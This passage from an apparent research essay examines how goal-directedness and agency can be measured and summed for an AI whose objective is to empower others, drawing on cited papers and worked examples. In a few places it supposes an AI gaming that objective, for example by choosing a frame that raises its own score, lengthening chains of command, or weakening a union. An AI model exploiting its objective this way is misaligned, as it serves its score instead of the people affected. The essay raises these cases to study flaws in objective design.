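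Looking inside the model is another way to separate error from indifference. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B move through grids drawn as text. They trained a small classifier to read from the model's internal activity where it took itself, the goal and the walls to be. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. Some of these matches are probably luck, because several moves are often equally good. But a score based on behaviour alone would still have counted many moves that made sense on the model's inaccurate map as a lack of purpose.

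The setting also affects how well a model pursues its goal. In *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models haggle over second-hand goods, either in ordinary chat or through the interface that models use to operate software tools. The tool interface also let the models keep their earlier reasoning. Without any retraining, switching from chat to the tool interface raised the share of negotiations in which Qwen3.8-Flash bought at or below its target price from 13% to 29%, and raised DeepSeek-v4-Flash's share from 7% to 16%. If the AI in the trading company weighted an assistant by such results, a change of interface could roughly double that assistant's weight.

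### People who hesitate, explore or are ill

Someone who is torn between two job offers and equally likely to take either scores 0 for goal-directedness on that choice, no matter which utility function the observer tries. But she may value having both offers more than someone who decided long ago would.

Variable choices can also be sensible. In *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, Wang and Wilson (2026) asked people to choose between two slot machines after seeing a few payouts from each. Participants picked the machine with the lower average more often when they had six choices left than when they had one, because they had more time to use what they learned. Suppose a person takes the better-looking machine 90% of the time on her last choice and 75% of the time when more remain. If U counts only the next payout, her score falls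 from 0.53 to 0.19 bits because she is planning ahead. Modeling the whole game would count some of the value of learning toward her score, but the observer would have to know which game she was playing.

Some apparent randomness comes from factors the observer has missed. Wang and Wilson give the example of a diner who avoids her favourite restaurant whenever a former partner is there. Her choices look erratic to anyone who doesn't know about the partner. Wang and Wilson secretly presented the same choice twice and estimated that at least 14% of the variability in their task came from details of the choice that their model had left out.

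Psychiatric research uses a parameter very close to β, called "inverse temperature", and a lower value means more variable choices. In *Reviewing explore/exploit decision-making as a transdiagnostic target for psychosis, depression, and anxiety*, Lloyd, Roiser and colleagues (2024) found that people with psychosis made more exploratory choices than people without it in eight of ten studies. Those eight studies did not separate deliberate exploration from random choice, and one study that did found no difference in random choice. For depression, six of ten clinical studies found more exploration and four found no difference. Of the six anxiety studies, three found more exploration and three found less.

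Pooling the data has not settled the matter. In *Reinforcement Learning in Patients With Mood and Anxiety Disorders vs Control Individuals*, Pike and Robinson (2022) used two kinds of meta-analysis to compare patients and healthy people. *Anhedonia is associated with computational impairments in reward and effort learning* reports that patients had a lower inverse temperature in the conventional analysis but not in the simulation-based one.

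A low value is also hard to interpret. *Learning and Choice in Mood Disorders* points out that variable choices may come from deliberate exploration or from a failure to learn what the options are worth, and that a change in how much someone values the options can cancel out a change in temperature. MEG has the same ambiguity, because doubling U and halving β gives the same policy. Someone who cares less about every outcome may therefore get the same low weight as someone who cares as much as ever but struggles to act accordingly. An AI that used these weights could give people less help because they were ill, even if the average difference between patients and others proved small.

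### Weights or a threshold

A designer could use the score as a weight or set a threshold above which every system counts fully. With weights, small measurement errors have small effects. If a person's true share of the maximum is 0.28 and the AI estimates 0.25, she loses about a tenth of her influence on the total. With a threshold of 0.26, the same error would exclude her entirely.

A threshold has the advantage of treating everyone above it equally. The worker who is right 80% of the time and her more decisive colleague would each count as one person, whereas weights would count the colleague more than three times as much as the worker. The threshold would have to be very low to protect people who are exploring or ill, and even then it would exclude someone who was completely undecided.

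Neither method puts the worker ahead of the thermostat. With the earlier weights, doubling the thermostat's options adds 1 bit to the AI's total. To add 1 bit through the worker, whose weight is 0.28, the AI would have to multiply her options by about twelve. A threshold of 0.5 would admit the thermostat and exclude the worker, and a threshold of 0.2 would admit both. No threshold admits only the worker, because her score is lower than the thermostat's.

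Thresholds are easier to defend when we use them to decide how closely to supervise a system. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a test by Chiappetta and Mahari that grades how stable an AI system's goals are, from systems that merely react up to ones that can restate a goal but are easily diverted from it. Each level is a threshold for managing risk. A harmless system graded too high gets more supervision than it needs, but no person loses protection.

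### Scores for the five cases

| System | Likely share of the maximum | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Office worker | Anywhere from 0 to 1 | Indecision, exploration, illness, or an observer who misunderstands her goals |
| Thermostat | 1 for the room's temperature | Tests with altered heaters |
| Trading script | 1 for placing its own orders; variable for profit | The market, or the choice of goal |
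| Language-model assistant | High when it does what users ask and U includes their requests | The prompt, the interface, or the difficulty of the task |
| Firm | High for profit when its decisions are predictable | Rivals that respond, or a different view of whose decisions they are |

The script's score for profit can change while its code stays the same. If it has to buy or sell each day, with equal stakes, and is right on 80% of days, it scores 0.28 bits per decision. If the market shifts so that it is right only half the time, it scores 0. If it is then right on only 20% of days, its score returns to 0.28, because MEG gives a reliable loser the same score as a reliable winner. An AI that used these scores as weights would stop helping the script when its results became random and start again once it was losing money consistently.

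## Whether agency depends on the observer's choices

The trading script can look perfectly goal-directed or completely aimless, depending on which goal the observer tests. Every other rule also required someone to choose something first, such as a list of actions or a set of variables. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that no better test will remove this requirement. It claims that we can measure a system's agency only relative to a reference frame, which is a set of commitments the observer makes beforehand. It also claims that these commitments are arbitrary. If both claims are right, an AI may be unable to learn whether to empower a system just by studying it.

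### Four conditions for agency

Abel and colleagues start from a definition of agency that Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde proposed in 2009, and divide it into four conditions. An agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to what it senses in pursuit of that goal. Abel and colleagues argue that we can't judge whether a system meets any of these conditions without first making a choice, so we can't judge whether it is an agent without one either.

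Niels Bohr's example of a person with a stick illustrates how to draw the boundary between an agent and its surroundings. Someone who feels their way along with a stick senses and acts through it, so it is reasonable to draw the boundary around the person and the stick together. If the same person is just carrying the stick home, the stick is part of their surroundings.

Software can have many boundaries of this kind. A program that learns from pictures may first pass them through several layers of a neural network, which we can count either as part of the agent or as part of the world that supplies it with processed pictures. Jiang (2019) points out in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* that this choice changes basic quantities, such as how much reward the best policy can expect. Suppose there are four equally likely pictures. The right response is "left" for the first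 three and "right" for the fourth, but the early layers make the last two look identical. Anything that receives the processed pictures can be right at most 75% of the time. A program that is right 75% of the time is therefore optimal if the layers are outside the boundary, but not if they are inside it, because better layers would allow 100%.

The second condition concerns where an action comes from. When a wrecking ball knocks over a wall, we could call falling the wall's action, but the energy came from the ball and its operator. A bird flapping its wings seems to be the source of its own movement. Abel and colleagues say that a causal model can distinguish such cases, but that the result depends on which variables the modeller includes.

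The most familiar difficulty is that an observer can find a goal to fit any behaviour. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal of doing so, and a rock fits the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A reward of zero for every outcome is consistent with any behaviour. To dismiss such goals, the observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for goals that are simple or that help with prediction.

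Whether a system meets the last condition, adaptation, depends on which changes in behaviour count. A fixed policy that maps each situation to an action adapts in the sense that its actions vary with the situation, but the mapping itself never changes. Abel and colleagues quote Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something.

The office thermostat can pass or fail each condition:

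| Condition | A choice on which the thermostat passes | A choice on which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Draw the line around its sensor and switch | Treat the whole heating system as one object |
| Source of action | Model only the switch and the boiler | Include the person who set the dial |
| Goal | Accept any goal that fits its behaviour | Accept only goals that predict better than a mechanical rule |
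| Adaptation | Count any response to the temperature | Count only a change in its switching rule |

Abel and colleagues make a philosophical argument for this, without a formal proof or a mathematical definition of a frame. They expect the objection to their first condition that choosing a boundary decides which system we are asking about, so two boundaries may pick out two different systems. They reply that their conclusion doesn't rest on the boundary alone. That is correct, since a system has to meet all four conditions to count as an agent, and one condition that depends on the frame can be enough to change the verdict.

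### Leaving variables out

Kenton and colleagues, whose causal definition supplies the second step of the argument, admit that what counts as an agent under this definition depends on which variables are in the model. Their example has three variables: the blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer, and whether its readings are correct.

A modeller who includes the blueprint, the thermometer and its readings finds that the designer would draw a different blueprint if people measured temperature on a different scale. The algorithm therefore labels the blueprint a decision and correct readings its goal. A second modeller leaves out the blueprint. The thermometer would still be built differently for another scale, so the algorithm labels the thermometer a decision. A third modeller keeps the blueprint but leaves out the readings, and the algorithm labels the thermometer the goal.

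Kenton and colleagues see no contradiction, because each of the three models is used to answer a different question about the thermometer. The designer's purpose appears in all three, though in different places. A modeller who included only the thermometer would find no agent, since the algorithm needs a second variable for a decision to respond to. That model is less informative than the others, and adding a variable would correct it. This is a reason to doubt that all choices of variables are equally good.

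More detail doesn't always settle the matter, however. In a common design for learning programs, called actor-critic, one part (the critic) predicts how much reward each action will bring, and another (the actor) chooses actions that the critic rates highly. In a detailed model, these are two agents. The actor pursues high ratings, the critic pursues accurate predictions, and neither pursues the reward itself. A coarser model that leaves out the critic's predictions has only one agent, which pursues the reward. Kenton and colleagues consider both descriptions accurate.

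They reject a third model, which includes all the variables but treats only the critic as an agent. Under that model, standard methods for analysing incentives would wrongly imply that the program isn't trying to influence the world around it. An observer can therefore choose either of the first two models, with one agent or two, but not the third.

### Interpreting machines as if they had goals

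Researchers who study "as-if" agency assume that an observer chooses whether to treat something as an agent. They ask which goals and beliefs the observer could consistently attribute to it.

In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) assume that we know exactly how a machine works inside. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the player can't see the whole state of the world and has to act on beliefs about it. An interpretation assigns a belief to each internal state of the machine. It is consistent if the beliefs update by Bayes' rule with each input, and if the machine always takes the best action given its current belief and the goal the observer attributes to it.

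Their example is a machine that stores one number, m, between 0 and 1. It outputs 1 if m is below 0.1188 and 2 otherwise, and a fixed formula updates m after each input. Biehl and Virgo interpret m as the machine's confidence that something hidden, say a switch, is in position 1 and not in position 2. At m = 0, the machine is certain of position 2 and outputs 1. In the interpretation, this output leaves the switch equally likely to be in either position. The machine then receives an input of 1, which has a probability of 1/5 if the switch is in position 1 and 3/5 if it is in position 2. By Bayes' rule, its confidence in position 1 should now be

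(½ × 1/5) / (½ × 1/5 + ½ × 3/5) = 0.25

The machine's own formula also moves m to 0.25. If it had moved m to 0.4, this interpretation would have been wrong.

Beliefs can be consistent without being true, so the switch doesn't need to exist. Biehl and Virgo therefore define an agent as a machine together with an interpretation of it. They take the boundary between the machine and its surroundings as given, so their method doesn't help decide which side of it Bohr's stick is on.

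An observer who sees only outward behaviour has far more freedom in how to interpret a system. McGregor and colleagues showed that every system has at least a trivial interpretation, and they also prove that for any deterministic system there is some goal for which its behaviour is the only optimal one. One can construct such a goal by imagining a world where the system loses all chance of success as soon as it departs from its actual behaviour. They call this, in a sense, a "no-go theorem", because optimal behaviour has no special features by which to recognise an agent.

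In the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) question whether anyone can separate agents from non-agents in principle by the kind of test that Orseau and colleagues use, which assumes that we already have a well-defined class of each. The theorem doesn't refute the test, since Orseau and colleagues can give a low prior weight to a goal as contrived as "do exactly what it does". But the weights then have to come from somewhere other than the behaviour. McGregor and colleagues concede that their framework can't yet identify the better interpretations.

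Observers can also explain the same behavior with different combinations of beliefs and goals. In one of the paper's examples, slightly simplified, a player has a 90% chance of winning on the first move. Winners go to room X, where pressing A wins again, and losers go to room Y, where pressing B wins. The player can't tell the rooms apart. Anyone who wants to win at least once should press B, because in room X they have already won. Two observers could both predict B but explain it differently. One could say that the player knows the odds and wants at least one win. The other could say that the player wants to win now and is convinced, wrongly in nine cases out of ten, that this is room Y.

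McGregor and colleagues suspect that limits on memory and computation will help to identify the better interpretations. They mention the puzzle of the absent-minded driver. In a simple version, the driver has to pass the first exit and take the second, but can't tell them apart or remember passing one. Always turning off fails, and so does never turning off. A driver who carries on with probability p at each exit succeeds with probability p(1 − p), which is highest, at 25%, when p is one half. Tossing a coin is therefore the best policy for a driver with no memory, though a poor one for a driver who can remember passing the first exit. An observer who doesn't know that the driver has no memory would underestimate how well the driver pursues the goal.

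### Relative but not arbitrary

The term "reference frame" comes from physics, where a quantity can be relative and still exact. If a passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second on a train moving at 30, their speed is 1 metre per second relative to the train and 31 relative to the track. Once we choose the frame, we have no further choice about what the passenger's speed is.

Several measures of agency also depend on the observer's choices. Tsiokos can calculate empowerment exactly in a small simulated world once the modeller has chosen what counts as outside the agent, which part of the outside to measure and how many steps to look ahead. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) define control relative to a set of good states that the observer names, such as room temperatures between 19 and 25 degrees. A system is a good regulator if there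 is at least one set of starting points, all of them good, that it never leaves.

Suppose the thermostat heats whenever the room is below 20 degrees, and the room gains or loses one degree at each step. The temperature will end up alternating between 19 and 20, so the thermostat is a good regulator for the range from 19 to 25. It is not a good regulator for the range from 22 to 25, because it lets the room cool below 22 from any starting temperature. The observer chooses the range, but the thermostat and the room determine whether the temperature stays within it. Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its environment, though these may be trivial. They regard the interpretation as optional but add that "the choice is not arbitrary", because the patterns that make it possible are real.

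The comparison with physics is limited. We can convert the passenger's speed from one frame to the other by adding the speed of the train, but nobody has a general rule for converting a judgment about agency, and Abel and colleagues leave the mathematics of frames to future work. One partial success is Jiang's analysis of a standard learning algorithm, which keeps the same assumptions and guarantees wherever we draw the boundary.

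Calling a frame arbitrary could mean that the system doesn't determine which frame we use, and the four claims support this. It could also mean that no frame is better than another, but that doesn't follow from the claims. A modeller who mistakes a clock signal for an agent's action, as in Tsiokos's earlier example, has chosen a frame and made an error.

Researchers can also test frames against each other by comparing their predictions. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their countries should pollute. They then introduced measures such as taxes, which changed what individual citizens wanted, and tried to predict the new pollution levels with a model that treated each country as a single agent with its own goal. They compared this model with a baseline that predicted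 no change.

| How each country votes | Error when countries are agents | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens report how much they value each outcome and pay for the cost to others | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| The median vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| One citizen, picked at random, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Treating countries as agents cuts the error by 95% under the first voting rule but raises it by 9% under the last. Random choices are hard for any model to predict, so some of that failure may be due to noise. Even so, the usefulness of treating countries as agents depends on how they make decisions, which the observer doesn't choose.

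Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent trivial if its policy stays the same however the other mechanisms in the model change. They also prove that changing the frame to a coarser model can't turn a system made up only of trivial agents into a non-trivial agent, provided that the coarser model correctly reproduces the effects of interventions and keeps every distinction among the system's inputs.

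The condition about inputs matters because a system's policy can seem to change when a modeller merges inputs to which it responds differently. Suppose a thermostat heats at 18 degrees and not at 21, but the modeller records both temperatures as "cool". In a draughty office, 80% of the cool readings are 18 degrees, so the thermostat heats 80% of the time when it is cool. After builders seal the windows, only 20% of the cool readings are 18 degrees, so it heats 20% of the time, although it still responds to each temperature as before.

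Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that, for the actor-critic program, the model with one reward-seeking agent is a valid simplification of the model with two. Intervening in the detailed model and then simplifying gives the same result as simplifying first and then making the corresponding intervention in the simpler model.

Predictive accuracy therefore rules out many frames, but it doesn't determine which one to use for an AI that is meant to empower others. The country model predicts pollution well under two of the voting rules, but that is no reason for an AI to empower countries instead of citizens. Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive or explanatory power could become a principle for selecting frames. A designer who adopted it would still have to decide what the AI should predict, and for whom.

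### Atoms, organisms and people with phones

An AI might come to divide up the world the way humans do without being told to. People who work on AI alignment have argued about this when discussing the proposal that a very capable AI should empower humanity as a whole.

One critic pointed out that there are many workable models of a person. An AI could treat the office worker as a homeostatic system that keeps its oxygen, water and vitamins in balance, or as a set of competing drives with different goals. It could also treat her as a collection of atoms whose only aim is to obey the laws of physics, or as a single agent made up of a human, her clothes and her phone. The critic was first concerned that an AI asked about human values might answer in terms of the wrong model. Empowerment has the same problem, because it depends on which part of the world is the agent and what its actions are.

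Each model would lead the AI to help in a different way. If the AI models the worker as a homeostatic system, it might keep her in a hospital bed. If it models her as atoms that obey the laws of physics, it would count locking her in a cupboard as harmless, because her atoms would still obey those laws. Treating the worker and her phone as one agent is more plausible, but it has the same fault as merging her with her assistant. An update that gave the phone more automatic replies, which she doesn't control, would increase the pair's empowerment without increasing hers.

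Jacob Cannell, who had made the proposal, replied that the critic had a different kind of AI in mind. He expected advanced AI based on deep learning to be roughly a virtual brain, and thought existing models already resembled parts of one. He argued that atoms, differential equations and revealed preferences are concepts people express in language. Brains don't use them to model other people, and empathy is much older than any of them. A brain-like AI would therefore come to see people much as we do.

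The critic agreed that evolution reliably teaches animals to model other minds, and that an AI trained in an environment like that of our ancestors would probably draw the boundary around humans in about the same place. But the critic argued that human ways of understanding minds suit human needs, so a different environment or learning algorithm could produce an AI that missed whole dimensions of what people value, or that made distinctions where people make none. The critic also denied that the alternative models require language, since using a model of the world usually feels like perceiving it. Even so, the critic decided that different AIs were more likely to agree on what it means to empower someone than on what that person values, and no longer considered finding the right concept the main worry.

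Cannell's argument depends on how similar an AI's training is to a human upbringing. Language models learn mostly from text, which is very different, but people wrote most of that text and it nearly always treats a person as one agent. This makes the model based on atoms an unlikely default. The text is less help with firms and AI assistants, which people describe inconsistently. Cannell also suspected that empathy learned in this way would widen, as some people's concern has widened to include animals, and that it would probably come to include AI. If so, a brain-like AI might start with the boundary people draw around agents and later move it.

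### Who chooses the frame

An other-empowerment objective therefore includes a choice of frame, even if no one states it. In the early experiments, the designers made this choice when they listed the actions available to the person beside the laser or the leader in the grid. In a system that learns its own model of the world, the frame depends largely on the training data and the learning algorithm. If the objective leaves the frame open, the AI can choose one itself, perhaps because that frame gives it a higher score.

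A designer could reduce the dependence on any one frame by testing each system under several and counting as agents only those that pass under all of them. The office worker passes whether we draw the boundary around her body or include her phone, and whether we allow her a day or a year to adapt. The thermostat fails if any of the frames requires it to change its own switching rule. This method resembles Jiang's search for results that don't depend on the boundary, but someone still has to choose the frames. The designer would have to leave out the frame that treats a whole human life as one fixed policy, because no person would pass under it.

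The result for the assistant could again depend on whether the designer treats a whole conversation or a single exchange as one round. Either choice could be consistent with the facts about the assistant, so the designer would have to defend the choice as a decision about whom the AI should help.

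## Firms, teams and other agents made of agents

The choice of frame decides whether the office worker counts as an agent and, when her firm is considered too, how many times the same influence counts. When she signs a contract for the company, both she and the company act, but the world changes only once. An AI that adds up empowerment has to determine whether the company is an agent and, if so, whether to add its empowerment to that of the people in it.

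### The case for group agents

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, defines an agent as something that represents how things are, has goals for how they should be, and can act on those representations to pursue its goals. This doesn't require a single body. Economists explain a firm's prices by treating the firm as a rational maximiser, and political scientists have modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as two players in a game. List argues that if we can't explain what an organisation does without attributing beliefs and goals to it, we have a provisional reason to think it really has them, which is the same kind of reason we have for believing in gravity. List treats successful prediction as evidence that something is an agent, whereas Dennett treats it as what makes something an agent.

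The argument doesn't cover every group. The pedestrians on a street at a given moment are not an agent, because treating them as one explains nothing. List also excludes workers on strike. They cooperate and may share an intention, but only the individual workers are agents.

"The firm believes" may be more than shorthand for what its managers believe. The best-known argument for this comes from voting. Suppose the trading company's board has three members, who agree that the company should open an office in Madrid if and only if the market is growing and the company can afford it.

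| | Is the market growing? | Can the company afford it? | Should it open the office? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent, even though each member's are consistent. List and Pettit prove in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that when propositions are logically connected like these, no procedure can do all of the following: accept any consistent opinions the members hold, treat all members alike, decide every proposition by the same rule, using only the votes on that proposition, and always give complete and consistent answers.

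The board therefore needs another rule. If it votes on the two reasons and lets the conclusion follow, it opens the office against the wishes of two of its three members. If it votes on the conclusion, it doesn't open the Madrid office and has to give up one of the reasons. Someone who knew exactly what Ana, Ben and Chloe thought still couldn't predict the board's decision without knowing its procedure.

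A board's decision can differ even more from its members' views. If there is a third condition, that the regulator will agree, and each member doubts a different condition, then each condition passes by two votes to one. A board that votes on each condition separately would therefore open an office that all three members oppose. An AI that had given this board more options would have increased the effect of a decision that no member wanted.

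Individualists accept the theorem but doubt that people vote as sincerely as they do in the example. Suppose Ben mainly wants to stop the Madrid office and knows that the board votes on reasons. He can vote that the market isn't growing, although he believes it is. That reason then fails by two votes to one, and the office stays closed. If the members cared more about the reasons and the board voted on the conclusion, they could misreport their view of the conclusion instead. In both cases the result follows from what the members want, so an observer would do better to treat the three members as the agents. Tactical voting can even put a board on record as believing something that every member knows to be false. This is awkward for the intentional stance, under which an agent's beliefs should be mostly true.

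The reply works best for a small board whose members know one another's views. In an airline with thousands of employees, hardly anyone could work out which opinion to misreport, yet we can still predict that the airline will sell cheaper tickets in a quiet month. In Jørgensen and colleagues' simulations, countries behaved like agents under some voting rules and not under others, which suggests that whether an organisation behaves like an agent varies from case to case.

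However, List agrees with the other side that a group can't act unless some of its members do, and this is the point that matters most for an AI that adds up empowerment. Even if the firm is an agent in its own right, it affects the world through its members' actions. List's argument is a reason to count the firm as an agent, but it doesn't show that the firm's bits of empowerment are additional to its members' bits.

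### One decision, three totals

Suppose a committee of three settles one yes-or-no question by majority. The committee as a whole controls 1 bit. To find one member's share, suppose the other two vote at random. A quarter of the time they both vote against her and she loses. Otherwise the outcome matches her vote, so it matches three times in four. Her vote is like the signal from a thermostat whose relay fails 25% of the time:

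E = 1 − H(0.25) ≈ 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits

The three members' individual amounts add up to about 0.57 bits, and counting the committee's 1 bit as well brings the total to about 1.57. The committee has about 0.43 bits more than its members' total because of combinations of votes. Any two members who agree to vote together control the outcome, though neither can alone.

These totals change when the committee works differently, even though it still decides the same question.

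| How the committee decides | Members only | Committee only | Members and committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| By majority, with random votes | 0.57 | 1 | 1.57 |
| The chair decides alone | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| By majority, but one member always votes yes, another always votes no, and the third votes at random | 1.64 | 1 | 2.64 |
| By majority, and all three always vote yes | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the third row, the member who votes at random decides the outcome and has 1 bit. Each of the other two could turn a 50-50 outcome into a certain one by switching sides, so each has log₂ 1.25, or about 0.32 bits.

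An AI scored on the members' total empowerment would gain 0.43 bits by abolishing the majority vote and letting the chair decide. It would gain more by keeping two members permanently at odds. Consensus would score worst, even if all three members were getting what they wanted, because no one could change the outcome alone.

If only the committee counts as an agent, what happens inside it doesn't affect the AI's objective. Majority rule, one-person rule and a rigged vote all score 1 bit.

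Counting both an organisation and its members as agents rewards the AI for routing influence through organisations. A freelancer who registers a company and becomes its only director can make the same choices as before, but each choice now counts twice. The total is also higher under one-person rule than under majority rule. When three people make a yes-or-no decision, it is 2 bits if one of them decides and 1.57 bits if the majority does, assuming that each person's influence is measured with the others voting at random.

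### Parts that add up to more than the whole

Double counting can occur without votes or people, as in the actor-critic program, where the actor takes whichever action the critic rates highest. Kenton and colleagues accept both the detailed model of the program, with two agents, and the coarser one, with a single agent, but the two models give different totals.

Suppose there are four actions, each leading to a different state. The actor can take any of them, so it has 2 bits of empowerment. The critic can get the actor to take any of them by rating that action highest, so it also has 2 bits. The detailed model gives a total of 4 bits, while the coarser model, with one reward-seeking agent, gives 2. An AI that counted both the parts and the whole would get 6 bits from a program that can bring about only four states.

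The committee members' individual empowerment adds up to less than the committee's because they vote in parallel and share control over the outcome. The actor and the critic work in sequence, and each could determine the result if the other kept to its usual policy. A firm contains both arrangements. If a trader picks one of 200 orders and a clerk types it in, each has log₂ 200, or 7.6 bits, of empowerment. A second clerk relaying the order between them would add another 7.6 bits. An AI that added up individuals' empowerment in this way could therefore raise its score by lengthening the chain of command, even though most office workers would not feel empowered by the change.

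Kenton and colleagues' causal test gives some reason to prefer the coarser model. If the actor's actions start to have different effects, the critic revises its ratings, but the actor changes its behavior only if the ratings change. The critic adapts to the world and the actor acts on it directly, so only the two together do both. A research department and a trading desk might divide their work this way. Kenton and colleagues add that anyone who keeps the two-agent model will need a way to measure the agents' joint influence, and that researchers have yet to develop one.

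### Teams of language models

List suggests that a group agent is a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics. A team of AI systems has the structure of such a group but no human members. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) reports that several leading AI companies now offer coding tools in which a user coordinates many instances of a language model on one project. The instances divide up the work, explore different approaches at once and check one another's results. If the language-model assistant in the office is made up of twelve instances, the AI has to decide whether to count the team as one agent, each instance as an agent, or both, which would make thirteen.

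In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) turn Kenton and colleagues' definition into three conditions that a system can meet to different degrees. The system produces actions towards an objective, represents how actions lead to outcomes, and adapts when that relation changes. They argue that a team can meet these conditions more fully than any of its members. For example, a user might give a task to one model, which sets a subtask for a second. Each model only chooses how to reach a goal that someone else set, but the pair has also chosen one of its own goals, the subtask. As the chain of subtasks grows, the user's instruction constrains each new one less. The researchers draw on psychology and neuroscience to explain how such agency could arise, but they don't measure it in a real team.

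Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tried to measure it by testing for synergy, which is information that the members carry jointly but none carries alone, like the 0.43 bits in the committee. Groups with an ordinary prompt showed strong synergy over time, but the agents' contributions were not well aligned with one another. Giving each agent a persona produced stable differences between them. When the prompt also told them to think about what the others might do, the agents complemented one another in pursuing the shared goal. Riedl concludes that changing the prompt can turn a mere collection of agents into an integrated collective.

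One added sentence could therefore create another agent for the list, even if every model in the team stayed the same. Synergy alone would also be a poor test for group agency, since Riedl's control groups had plenty of it.

Differences between members don't settle whether a group is an agent either. *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (2026) examines whether seven language models develop different behaviour in group conversations when nobody assigns them roles. Two other language models classified the 13,786 messages from 208 conversations on six kinds of behaviour. Distinct patterns of behaviour could help an AI tell the members of a team apart, but pedestrians on a street also differ from one another without forming an agent together.

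The size of the counting error depends on how the team is organised. *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (2026) classifies teams as centralised, decentralised or hybrid. In a centralised team, a coordinator chooses each step and other models carry it out, so the parts can add up to more than the whole, as in the actor-critic program. A decentralised team that decides by voting is more like the committee, and its parts can add up to less. Two teams that control the same outcomes could therefore have very different totals, and a fixed discount per member wouldn't correct for this.

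### Counting only individuals

Heitzig and Potham avoid adding groups to their members by means of an axiom they call Individualism, under which the total depends only on the power of each individual human. Their aggregator is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where the sum runs over all humans, I is each one's individual power, and ξ is a positive number that sets how strongly the formula favours people with little power. Extra power for someone who already has a great deal barely changes the sum.

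This score ranks the committee's procedures differently from the plain sum of capacities. Take ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, ignore discounting, and count the present state as one goal that everyone has already attained. Under majority rule, each member attains a "yes" or a "no" with probability ¾, so

I = log₂(1 + 2 × (¾)²) ≈ 1.09 bits

for all three, and P ≈ −0.50. If the chair decides alone, the chair has 1.58 bits and the other two have 0.58 each, which gives P ≈ −0.74. An AI with this objective would keep the majority vote.

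The formula would give strange results if a designer added companies to it. A firm with 30 bits of power would contribute about a billionth to the sum, so including it would hardly matter. A dormant shell company with no power would contribute 1, as much as a person with no power. Heitzig and Potham prove that for ξ = 1, no gain to someone who has 1 bit can make up for another's fall from 1 bit to zero. If the other were a shell company, the AI would have to protect the company's last bit of power, even if the person had to forgo a large gain.

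Counting only individuals as agents undervalues people who get most of their influence by acting together. Suppose a union with a million members votes on whether to strike. If each member treats the others' votes as random, she has less than half a millionth of a bit of influence over the result. The members' combined total is about 0.46 bits, and it stays close to that however large the union grows. An AI that maximised the plain sum of individual influence would give up the union's right to strike to let one person choose between two desks, because that choice is worth 1 bit.

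Heitzig and Potham's measure has a similar limitation. When it estimates what one person can achieve, it averages everyone else's behaviour over all the goals they might have. Even if every member of the union wants higher pay, the estimate for each member still assumes that the others might want anything.

The loss may show up elsewhere in the score. A successful strike raises wages, and people with more money have more options later, so an AI that looked far enough ahead would have a reason to protect the union. Protecting the union only for its effects on people matches List's view of how organisations should be treated. List would grant firms and AI systems legal rights only where this serves people, as it does when a university owns buildings and signs contracts. For List, intrinsic moral significance requires at least the potential for conscious experience, which firms lack. But the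 union members' protection then depends on the AI's forecast of wage bargaining. If the AI underestimates what the union achieves, nothing else in the score will stop it from weakening the union.

### Counting only the top level

A designer could also avoid double counting by counting only the firm and not the people inside it. The committee then has its 1 bit, and the actor and critic have 2 bits between them. But the people no longer count toward the score. If the company gained the power to reassign or dismiss any employee without notice, it would have more options and the AI's score would rise. A state could likewise score higher by controlling its citizens more closely.

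It is also unclear which level is the top. The office worker belongs to a company, a union and a state, and the company may operate in a dozen states. In a strike, the rule would strongly favor the company. The company counts as a group agent, while the strikers don't form one on List's account. As employees, they already count as part of the company they are striking against.

### Measuring collective power

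In a footnote, Heitzig and Potham mention a way to relax Individualism. A designer could define the collective power of any group of humans by the group's ability to attain collective goals, and base the total on the power of all such groups.

The committee has seven possible groups: three individuals, three pairs and the whole committee. Under majority rule, each pair controls the outcome, so the groups' capacities total 0.57 + 3 + 1 = 4.57 bits. If the chair decides alone, only the four groups that include the chair have any influence, and the total is 4 bits. The AI would now prefer majority rule even with a plain sum, because the score includes what any two members can do together. It would also value the union's right to strike, which any majority of the members can use.

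A total of 4.57 bits is still far too high for a decision worth 1 bit. The Shapley value is game theory's standard way to divide joint control. It adds the members one at a time in every possible order and gives each member the average of what she contributes on joining. Each member gets a third of a bit under majority rule, while a chair who decides alone gets the whole bit. The shares always add up to 1 bit, so no control is counted twice. An aggregator that favours the less powerful would rank majority rule above decision by the chair alone.

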